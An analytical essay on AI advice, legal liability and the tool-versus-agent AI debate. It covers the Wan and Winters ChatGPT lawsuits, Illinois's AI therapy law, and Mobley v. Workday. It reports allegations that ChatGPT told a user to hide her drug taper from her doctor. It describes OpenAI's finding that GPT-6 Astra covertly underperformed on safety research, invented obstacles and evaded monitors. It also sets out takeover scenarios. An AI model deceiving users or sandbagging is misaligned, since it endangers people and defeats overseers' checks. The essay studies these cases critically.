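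Dupré (2026) recounts in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that Wan sent ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025 and called it a friend. When she asked about cutting her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor, it allegedly told her she could and that this was a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment." Several medical professionals told The New York Times they had never heard the term.

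In November 2025, Wan learned that Amazon was eliminating her job. She had until mid-February to find another one or leave the country, and she worried that her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, was slowing her speech in interviews. In January she asked ChatGPT about lowering her daily dose from 400 milligrams to 300, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), which draws on a newspaper's review of her chats. ChatGPT called the idea reasonable and, as she asked for more, drew up schedules for lower doses.

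EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the complaint's timeline. The taper plan began on January 16 and went to a zero dose in about 25 days. Before a doctor's appointment on January 29, ChatGPT allegedly advised Wan not to mention the taper, and afterward praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about February 12. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per milliliter of blood, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's normal range.

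The drug's label, which anyone can look up, warns against stopping abruptly and recommends a taper of at least two weeks, with the dose falling by about half each week. Wan's schedule took longer than that minimum, so its overall length was consistent with this general advice. The alleged mistake, and the danger, lay in deciding that she, with her history, should stop at all. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, said he would not have considered even a reduction.

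If the allegation about the appointment is true, ChatGPT also discouraged the review that the decision-support exemption depends on. Wan could not judge the schedule herself, and the doctor, who could have, did not know about it.

Wan expressed worry about the taper at least 158 times, by the newspaper's count. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that she consult a medical professional, but in many conversations it did not. After she told it about an apparent seizure during a phone call with her father, it told her not to worry too much about her health. In her last days it told her to stay at zero and said "you must persevere."

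Her parents still have to prove that the taper caused her death, since this kind of sudden death also happens to people who take their medication. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT does not replace medical care. It also noted that Wan had used GPT-4o, an older model that the company withdrew from ChatGPT on February 13. The withdrawal may limit future harm, but the claim concerns what the model did in January. No court has ruled on the allegations.

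### Using a licensing law to win damages

Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice that he says nearly killed him. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he asked ChatGPT in 2024 how two of his conditions were generally connected. By February 2025 he was asking about a test result, and ChatGPT asked whether the result was his and offered to help with a treatment plan tailored to his symptoms. The complaint alleges that warnings to see a doctor became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

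ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed a nervous system disorder and encouraged Winters to rest in a recliner and limit his movement. He went into intensive care with blood clots in both lungs on July 13, 2025, hours after ChatGPT had allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous. His doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots.

Winters cites California's ban on practicing medicine without a license to strengthen his negligence claim. Under California's evidence code, if a defendant broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law exists to prevent, the court presumes the defendant was careless. OpenAI would then have to prove it took reasonable care. Unlike LegalZoom's customers, Winters must also show that the advice injured him.

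Courts have not always accepted this use of licensing laws. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical license was not evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly. New York's legislature later changed that rule for people who practice medicine without authorization. The older rule has some logic, because the lack of a license is weak evidence that a particular piece of advice was bad.

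Winters also relies on a newer California law, which forbids AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed human. The law expressly covers any "person or entity" that develops or deploys such a system, so OpenAI could not avoid it by arguing that ChatGPT is not a person. But it took effect around January 1, 2026, more than five months after Winters went to the hospital. A confident tone is also weak evidence that a chatbot was posing as a human doctor.

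The complaint also mentions a part of California law that fits these cases better. The state lets unlicensed practitioners offer some health services if they disclose that they have no license and stay within certain limits. For example, they may not recommend stopping a prescription drug or willfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. A chatbot within those limits could still explain test results or suggest questions for a doctor, but it could not have written Wan's schedule.

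The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over ChatGPT's advice about combining drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes his mother as saying, "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today." OpenAI gave much the same answer as in Wan's case. The complaint links "personally-tailored" advice to the unlicensed practice of medicine, and OpenAI's usage policy uses a similar phrase, "tailored advice."

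### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

In August 2025, Illinois enacted a law specifically for mental health, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which regulates AI by task. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling appointments and processing insurance claims. They may also use it for supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, but need the client's written consent if the AI works from a recording or transcript of a session.

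The therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with them. AI may draft a treatment plan only if she reviews and approves it. Therapy notes can be as closely tailored to one client as a treatment plan, so the law, like the FDA's exemption, depends on who makes the decision. The law is stricter about conversations than the exemption is, because it bans AI from holding therapeutic conversations even when a therapist supervises them.

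The act also forbids any individual, corporation or entity from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Because the ban explicitly covers corporations, it does not raise the dispute over whether Illinois's Attorney Act applies to OpenAI.

The act exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy." A general chatbot that comforts a depressed user might therefore escape the ban if its maker never calls this therapy, but a company could not offer a chatbot as a treatment for depression even if it had built and tested it for that purpose. This gives companies a reason to avoid clinical claims, and perhaps the clinical testing needed to support them.

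### People who have no doctor to ask

The best argument against such restrictions is that many people have no professional to ask. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classifies as short of mental health professionals. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* cites OpenAI data showing that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users ask about health care each week. This usage is evidence of demand, but it doesn't establish whether the answers help.

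A trial published in 2025 by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth provides direct evidence that a therapy chatbot can help patients. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety, larger improvements than in the waiting-list group. A waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get no treatment. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the result may not hold for an unsupervised chatbot. Illinois's law would prevent a company from offering Therabot to the public as therapy.

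The evidence on general medical advice is less encouraging. In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the scenarios directly, language models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group using their usual sources, such as search engines. Users often left out important details or misread the replies. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the study shows that the quality of a tailored answer depends on which facts the patient thinks to provide.

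AI advice has also helped when a professional receives it. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o, the model Wan used. The tool checked their notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but their patients did not report significantly better recoveries.

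These findings support keeping a professional involved when the patient has one, but they do not justify refusing to answer patients who don't. Winters wants a court to order hard-coded refusals of questions about diagnosis and treatment. As with legal questions, such refusals would block bad answers but also good ones, such as a warning that tenderness like his might mean a blood clot.

Wan had doctors and saw one 13 days into the taper. If the chatbot had told her to show the schedule at that appointment, the doctor would have had a chance to stop the taper.

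## The debate over tool AI and agent AI

ChatGPT drew up a schedule for Bowen Wan, but she decided each day whether to follow it. Since about 2012, people worried about much more powerful AI have argued over whether it could be kept safe the same way, with software recommending and a person acting. In this debate, an agent is a system that pursues a goal, whether or not anyone appointed it to act for them, which differs from the legal sense of the word. A tool only gives a person information.

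### Google Maps

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a small research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The group expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to maximize a "utility function", a numerical score for outcomes. It wanted to work out in advance how to make that score compatible with human values. Karnofsky thought that even a carefully checked attempt at this had a more than 90 percent chance of ending badly, and that the group had overlooked a safer design.

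Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A traveler who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He saw no reason for the program to trick her, because it gains nothing if she takes its route.

He described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. The chatbot that proposes a settlement to a tenant and the AI agent that e-mails the offer to her landlord could therefore make the same calculation, with the same tailoring and judgment, and differ only in outward action.

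The argument has two premises. One is that programmers can separate planning from execution, as Karnofsky believed they could in nearly all existing software. The other is that the summary is a plain report, which the program does not choose for its effect on the reader.

Some people objected that a tool would have to gather data, which is a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work from the data it had and recommend what else to collect. Others argued that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such people would probably ignore theories about safe goals too, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

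### Choosing what to show a person

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, disputed the second premise. A traveler can understand a route drawn by Google Maps, but the chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of possible positions. If a program proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, humans could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. A useful program would have to choose among possible explanations by predicting what each would lead the user to believe. It would then be searching for output that has a particular effect on a person, which is much closer to what an agent does.

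The danger depends on whether the program scores its answers by accuracy or by outcomes. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, having predicted that he will then kill himself. The prediction is accurate, and his death ends the disease at no cost. A program that scored outcomes might tell him something false because believing it would lead him to a high-scoring result.

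Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even answering questions requires goals, because a system has to decide how to think. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the critique, includes Karnofsky's response that the argument was vague and didn't account for how ordinary software already works. The argument about explanations is better because it identifies where the influence on the user would come from.

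The strength of this argument depends on how many choices go into presenting the output. A program that recommends half the usual dose of apixaban can print the label's rule beside the patient's age and weight. Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit requires many more choices, such as which risks to mention first and how confident to sound. A designer could fix some of these choices by rule, so that nothing selects the wording for its effect on the user. Chatbots generally don't work that way, since developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers.

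Yudkowsky also denied that software usually makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the small part of software that shows them something.

Karnofsky later became less confident. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once considered the tool-agent distinction a strong candidate to explain why experts seemed unconcerned about AI risk, but had since concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behavior, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and modern neural networks are hard to inspect. He still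 thought the tool approach had some potential.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible AI systems into four kinds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for another. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands. A tool is software that its makers did not design to pursue goals. An AI agent told to negotiate one settlement for the tenant would be a genie, while one that managed her housing for years, deciding when to move and whom to sue, would be closer to a sovereign.

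A user might not be able to tell an oracle from a tool, because both return answers. But an oracle with a goal could use its answers to pursue that goal, for instance by steering people toward easy questions.

Bostrom thought tools could become dangerous through their search for solutions. A programmer might specify what counts as success and leave the software to find out how to achieve it. If the problem is hard enough, the software may also have to plan the search, including which data to gather and how to use its computing power. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Bostrom's warning that such a plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. He concluded that it could be better to build an agent openly, because programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine its output.

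This argument holds only if the search process can also act on the plans it finds. Software confined to a fixed amount of computing power might produce a plan to seize more without being able to carry it out. Karnofsky's separation of planning from execution would help prevent the software from acting on such a plan, provided the separation also covered the software's internal steps.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, describes how a tool could become an agent without any hidden process. Someone asks a tool for the best plan given her resources, which include the AI itself. The tenant's chatbot could correctly advise her that her best chance is to let it negotiate with the landlord, and she would turn it into an agent by taking that advice.

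### Why competition might favor agents

Branwen, who writes under a pseudonym and first published the essay in 2016, argues that tools will lose out even if they are safer. The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, which describes how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If human approval takes half the time of each stock trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. The human also becomes less useful as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 players were increasingly losing through human errors, including misclicks. Branwen thinks people ultimately want the result, such as arriving without having driven, and that good directions are only a substitute.

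The other half of Branwen's argument is that agents can become more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records did not contain. Branwen adds that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

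Branwen acknowledges that this last step assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The argument also covers only performance. A brokerage that has to pay for a disastrous trade may accept a slower process with a human in it, and Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare catastrophes could delay the adoption of agents. Large language models complicate the claim about intelligence because they acquired much of their ability by predicting existing text, without acting on anything.

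One of Branwen's examples is a change to YouTube's recommender that added no new outward action. Viewers saw a personalized list of videos before and after. YouTube used to choose recommendations by predicting what a user would watch next, then adopted a reinforcement learning method that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state."

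### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that very capable AI could take the form of a large collection of services instead of the single general agent that others assumed. Each service would perform a particular task with limited time and resources. One might translate a contract, another might search case law, and others might develop new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, but none would need lasting goals of its own.

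Drexler assumes that companies can divide valuable work into bounded tasks and that specialized systems will do those tasks at least as cheaply as a general one. In his essay, Branwen summarizes Drexler as predicting that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Bostrom had already objected that the range of tasks in a modern economy is enormous and keeps changing, so software that learns new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler could answer that developing new software is also a service, but someone still has to decide how the services fit together, and customers may prefer to give that job to an agent.

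Drexler did not claim that agents would be harmless or that nobody would build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated." It adds the concern that anyone who can build safe general systems could easily use the same methods to build dangerous agents, whether or not the safe systems contain tools.

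### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio revived the idea of powerful AI without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues identify three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another). They argue that the dangers of losing control of an AI arise only when it has all three, and propose a "Scientist AI" that is intelligent but has no goals and very little ability to act.

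The system would consist of a world model, which would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine, which would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. In principle each question has one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the system would have no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world.

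Wan could have asked such a system how likely she was to have a dangerous seizure if she stopped lamotrigine within 25 days. The answer would have been closely tailored to her without telling her what to do, whereas ChatGPT allegedly told her to persevere.

A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or its answers had no influence. That would also address Yudkowsky's example of the patient, because the program could not take the patient's reaction to its answer into account.

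The main difficulty is that the single correct answer exists only for a perfectly trained system, and a real one would approximate it. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that answer, but they have no guarantee for a system of any particular size. They also want the system to summarize its reasons, so Yudkowsky could ask how it would choose what to include.

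A user could also build an agent out of a Scientist AI. She would ask it what someone should do to achieve a goal, have another program carry out the answer, then report the result to the Scientist AI and ask again. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an answer if the probability of harm is too high. They think laws and treaties are also necessary, because technical safeguards alone cannot prevent misuse.

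### A causal test of agency

All of these proposals need a way to tell whether a system has goals, which its output may not reveal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a formal test in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, agents are systems that would change their policy (the rule they use to choose actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intends 75 percent of the time and slips the opposite way 25 percent of the time. There is a 90 percent chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10 percent chance that it is on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30.

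An experimenter reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Going left now gives the 70 percent chance, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 percent of the time. A rock blocking a pipe fails the test, since it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

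Two further experiments show what the mouse is trying to get. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of reaching the cheese. If the experimenter instead stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position, the choice has no effect at all, and the mouse should stop adapting to the location of the cheese as well. A system that still changed its rule would be doing so for some reason other than the consequences of its actions.

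Thermostats are harder to classify. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that a finished reinforcement learning system whose rule no longer changes is usually not an agent by their definition, but the process that trained it is.

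### A route-finder and a recommender

A driver has to cross a city at 8 a.m. The river road takes 30 minutes and the highway takes 33. A fixed route-finder recommends whichever road has the shorter predicted time, so it shows her the river road.

Suppose drivers begin to distrust the program and do the opposite of what it recommends. A system that aimed to get them across the city quickly would learn to show them the highway so that they would take the river road. The fixed route-finder would still show the river road, so it is not an agent. It may switch to the highway if traffic slows the river road to 40 minutes, but it would be applying the same rule to new data.

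A second program retrains every night on whether drivers followed its advice. Drivers know the highway, so they follow 80 percent of its recommendations to take it, but only 60 percent of its recommendations to take the river road. The program learns to recommend the highway, even though the highway is slower. If a publicity campaign raised the river road's acceptance rate to 90 percent, the program would learn to recommend the river road instead, though neither road had become faster. Its rule would change because drivers responded differently to its output, so the program and its training process together pass the test.

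On a morning when roadworks slow the river road to 36 minutes, both programs send the driver to the highway. They may have used the same facts about her, and their recommendations are equally tailored and look identical on her screen. But the fixed program chose the highway because it was faster, and the other chose it because she was likely to accept the recommendation. She could not learn this from the recommendation itself, so someone would have to examine how the programs were trained or run experiments on them.

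The test can therefore help establish allegiance by showing whether a program adapts to the user's travel time or to something the provider profits from. Nippon Life would need similar evidence to support its allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a recommender of news or videos. Other researchers had worried that such a system would push users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Tom Everitt, a co-author, had earlier proposed with other colleagues that the system maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of her actual clicks. But engineers commonly build such a model from past clicks. If recommendations began to change people's opinions in a new way, the click data would change, then the model, and then the recommendations, so the system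 could still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

The test also partly resolves the disagreement over Google Maps. Branwen calls it a "secret agent" because he assumes that Google constantly experiments on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. Karnofsky could be right that the route-finding algorithm is a tool, and Branwen could be right that the algorithm and the company that adjusts it together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on which variables the investigator includes. The test alone is therefore a poor way to decide who is legally responsible, because almost any product with attentive designers counts as an agent if the boundary is wide enough to include them.

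Language models also weaken the distinction between a finished system and its training. If a user tells a finished model that a website's "submit" button now deletes the form, the model can change its plan at once. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when told of such a change, and the same reasoning would apply to the model. A chatbot that only gives advice could therefore pass the test, although passing would not make it anyone's legal agent.

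### The predictions in late 2026

Karnofsky was right that one system can work as both a tool and an agent. The same model can answer a question in a chat window or carry out a task once a developer connects it to a browser. But developers have gone beyond tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Branwen had predicted the same commercial pressure.

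Agents have also improved quickly on one test of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, running at high effort, scored 41.3 percent on the same index. It reported scores of about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

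These scores show that agents can complete some paid projects to a professional standard. They are weaker evidence for Branwen's claim that agents are more intelligent than tools, because the index does not measure how well a freelancer would do with advice from the same model. The results also fit part of Drexler's view, since each project is a bounded task that ends when the client receives the work. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects, so a client who delegates one has good reason to check the result.

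Checking a system's work is harder when the system does worse than it can and hides this. OpenAI described such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI reported that, on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when framed as research on making AI more capable.

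OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and said that for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. Researchers can respond to an open refusal by reconsidering the task or giving it to someone else. A model that does worse work without saying so hides from them a judgment that nobody asked it to make.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that engineers cannot make AIs docile just by wanting to, because training them to be more effective also makes them more driven. OpenAI's report gives this some support, since the gap grew during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so such training may not always produce this behavior.

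The finding is also a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, even though the tasks involved writing code rather than advising a user. He relied on a person to read a tool's output and decide what to do with it. If a model deliberately gave weak advice about a treatment or a lawsuit, its user would still make the final decision, but she would probably not know that the model could have given a better answer. OpenAI reported that even its own monitors mostly missed the behavior.

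## Software that acts for a business: Mobley v. Workday and Moffatt v. Air Canada

A job applicant can't ignore the software that ranks her application the way a tenant can ignore a chatbot's advice, because the employer chose the software and receives the ranking. She may never learn that a program was involved. If the ranking is biased, she can try to hold the employer responsible. In Mobley v. Workday, a California case, applicants are also trying to hold the software's supplier responsible.

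### Derek Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He has worked in finance, IT support and customer service, and he has anxiety and depression. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations. Since 2017, he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and was rejected every time. The requirements for one job, at Hewlett Packard, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

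Businesses subscribe to Workday's software to collect and process applications. Workday said on its website that the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward." Mobley alleged that the software relied on biased training data and on personality tests that people with depression tend to do worse on, and that it recommended whom to accept or reject. His résumé listed Morehouse and a graduation year of 1995, from which a program could infer his race and age.

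In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers that had rejected him. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. A rejection by a single employer would prove very little, but all of the employers used Workday's platform.

### Delegating a hiring function

Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024, and he then added two more theories, according to the law firm Proskauer. One was that Workday was the employers' agent, and in July 2024 Lin let the case go forward on that theory.

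Lin began with the text of the federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. These laws apply to employers, and each defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts in other regions had held outside companies liable as agents when an employer delegated to them a function that employers traditionally perform. In one of these cases, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher retirement payments than women. Lin noted that the court in that case had considered only which function the employer handed over. If how the administrator performed that function mattered, it could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

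Rejecting applicants and deciding whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer. Mobley alleged that employers delegated these functions to Workday, and that its software took part in the decisions instead of applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way." A rejection sent at 1:50 a.m. made it plausible that the decision was automated.

Lin gave spreadsheets and e-mail as examples of software that would fail this test. An employer might use a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and drop everyone over 40, or use e-mail to reject applicants. The makers of those programs would not be the employer's agents, because neither product helps decide whom to hire.

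Lin sometimes wrote loosely of an "automated agent," but she held that the company, Workday, could be the agent, so her ruling fits the Restatement's position that a program is only an instrument. Mobley's theory is that Workday acts for employers through its software, much as Nippon Life says OpenAI practices law through ChatGPT.

### Who would be liable otherwise?

Before the May 2024 hearing, Lin sent the parties a hypothetical question, which Workforce Bulletin quotes. In it, a vendor knowingly sells employers a service that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable.

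The hypothetical is persuasive about deliberate discrimination, but Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated intentionally. An employer can be liable for a test with a disparate impact even if it didn't know the test was biased, so for the claims that survived, there would be a smaller gap in liability if the vendor couldn't be sued. Suing the vendor still has a practical advantage, because one employer may have too few applicants to reveal a pattern that could show up across all of Workday's customers.

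Workday also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as their employer's agents. Lin thought the reasons for that rule did not apply to Workday. A supervisor has limited money, and her employer controls her closely enough to correct her behavior once it has to pay damages. Nobody had alleged that employers controlled Workday that closely.

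### What Lin did not decide

Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they made his claims plausible. She did not find that Workday's software had rejected him or that it was biased.

*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, points out that the 1:50 a.m. rejection may instead have come from software that only applied a simple "knockout" rule set by the employer, such as a minimum qualification. A fast rejection is good evidence that the process was automated, but it does little to show who chose the criterion.

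Mobley also lost several claims. The employment-agency theory failed again because such agencies "procure" workers, which means finding candidates, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. His intentional discrimination claim failed because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted a discriminatory result, and awareness of one would not be enough. Lin dismissed a California claim that Workday had aided the employers' discrimination, but allowed Mobley to revise it.

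### The case through 2026

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim if they were 40 or over, had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and "were denied employment recommendations." *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes one of the features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low."

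Workday said it did not recommend anyone, because its AI could not reject an applicant without the employer's participation. Lin replied that taking part in a decision covers more than making it automatically, and that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation. But she excluded applicants whom the software had screened only by criteria the employer chose, since Workday's role would then be no different from a spreadsheet's.

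That July, Lin added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs (2026).

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists mixed results for both sides in 2026. In January the judge criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers, saying evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel." On June 1 Workday won the right to withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, so the applicants can't use what might be the most direct evidence about the software. Three weeks later Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters in the state. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether the age-discrimination statute allows disparate-impact claims by job applicants, not just employees. Two federal appeals courts have said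 it does not. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees, the federal age claim will fail whether or not Workday is anyone's agent.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify broader classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and gave no opinion on causation.

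Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's many rejections, because an employer can use Workday's platform without its AI. But it does not show that the AI is fair. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts can't be used to determine whether the features changed an applicant's chances. Determining that would require comparing how older and younger applicants scored. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

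### Who sets the criteria, and who has control?

In a 2025 brief, Workday argued that its recruiting software, like Microsoft Word, is an off-the-shelf product that customers use however they like. They can switch features off, ignore a score or read every application themselves. A customer can also set the software to reject everyone who is unwilling to relocate, but Workday says this involves no AI and no decision by Workday.

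Lin's test already covers the relocation example. The comparison with Word is much less convincing for Candidate Skills Match, because Word does not rate the people whose letters it prints. An employer that turns on the feature has decided that skills matter, but the software determines which words in a résumé count as skills and how close a match is. The employer can ignore the result, but that does not mean the employer made that judgment.

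Another objection is that agency at common law requires the principal to have control over the agent. Chang (2026) acknowledges in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, that an employer cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules or supervise them as they run. Workday might therefore be an independent contractor that is not an agent.

Chang replies that agency requires only a right of control, even if the principal never uses it. Under the Restatement, someone such as a lawyer can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control her professional judgment. Employers can reconfigure Workday's software, audit its results, override a score or cancel the contract. Chang calls this "functional control inversion," because the employer keeps the legal right to control the vendor while the vendor's software does the screening.

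This answers the objection reasonably well. Priceline's customers could not intervene after submitting a bid, whereas an employer can change the settings or disregard a score before rejecting anyone. Workday's two defenses also conflict, because the more it emphasizes that customers configure and overrule its software, the easier it is to show that they control it. But the buyer of a spreadsheet has much the same powers, so control cannot distinguish an agent from the seller of a tool.

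Chang uses decisional weight, or how much the software's output counts in the final decision, to determine whether a vendor is an agent. The vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override the software's recommendations, even though they are free to, but not if recruiters treat the recommendations as one consideration among several. Applicants could support their case with a vendor's advertisements about saved screening time, or with statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

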